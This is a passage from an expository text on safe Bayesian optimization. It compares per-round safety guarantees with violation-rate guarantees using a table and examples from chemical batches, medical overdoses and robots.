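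### When is a violation rate acceptable?

Over 1,000 rounds, the two kinds of guarantee compare as follows:

| | Per-round safety, δ = 0.01 | Violation rate, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | At most a 1% chance of any violation | At most 10 violations |
| Assumptions about the function | Correct class and norm bound, safe start | Safe start |
| Assumptions about the noise | Sub-Gaussian with known R | No noise, or independent errors with a known tail bound |
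| If the function class or norm bound is wrong | No limit | The same limit |

With noisy readings, the limit of 10 violations holds only with probability 1−δ.

Limiting the failure rate is sensible if each failure has a modest cost and the trial can be repeated. If each failed batch in a chemical plant costs $500, a 1% limit keeps the loss to $5,000 over 1,000 batches, however wrong the model is. A learner with a per-round guarantee would probably lose nothing if its assumptions were correct, but with a wrong model it could in principle spoil every batch and lose $500,000.

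The calculation changes if a violation can do lasting harm. If each overdose has an independent 5% chance of causing permanent injury, ten overdoses carry about a 40% chance of at least one injury. The violation rate also doesn't reflect the size of each overdose, so a reading just above the limit counts the same as one at four times the limit. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* itself warns that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

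If the first violation destroys the robot or kills the patient, the learner has no later rounds in which to use the feedback. Choosing a very small α doesn't help. Over 1,000 rounds, an α below 0.001 allows no violations, but a learner with a starting score of 0 has no safety margin in the first round, so its first action may be unsafe.
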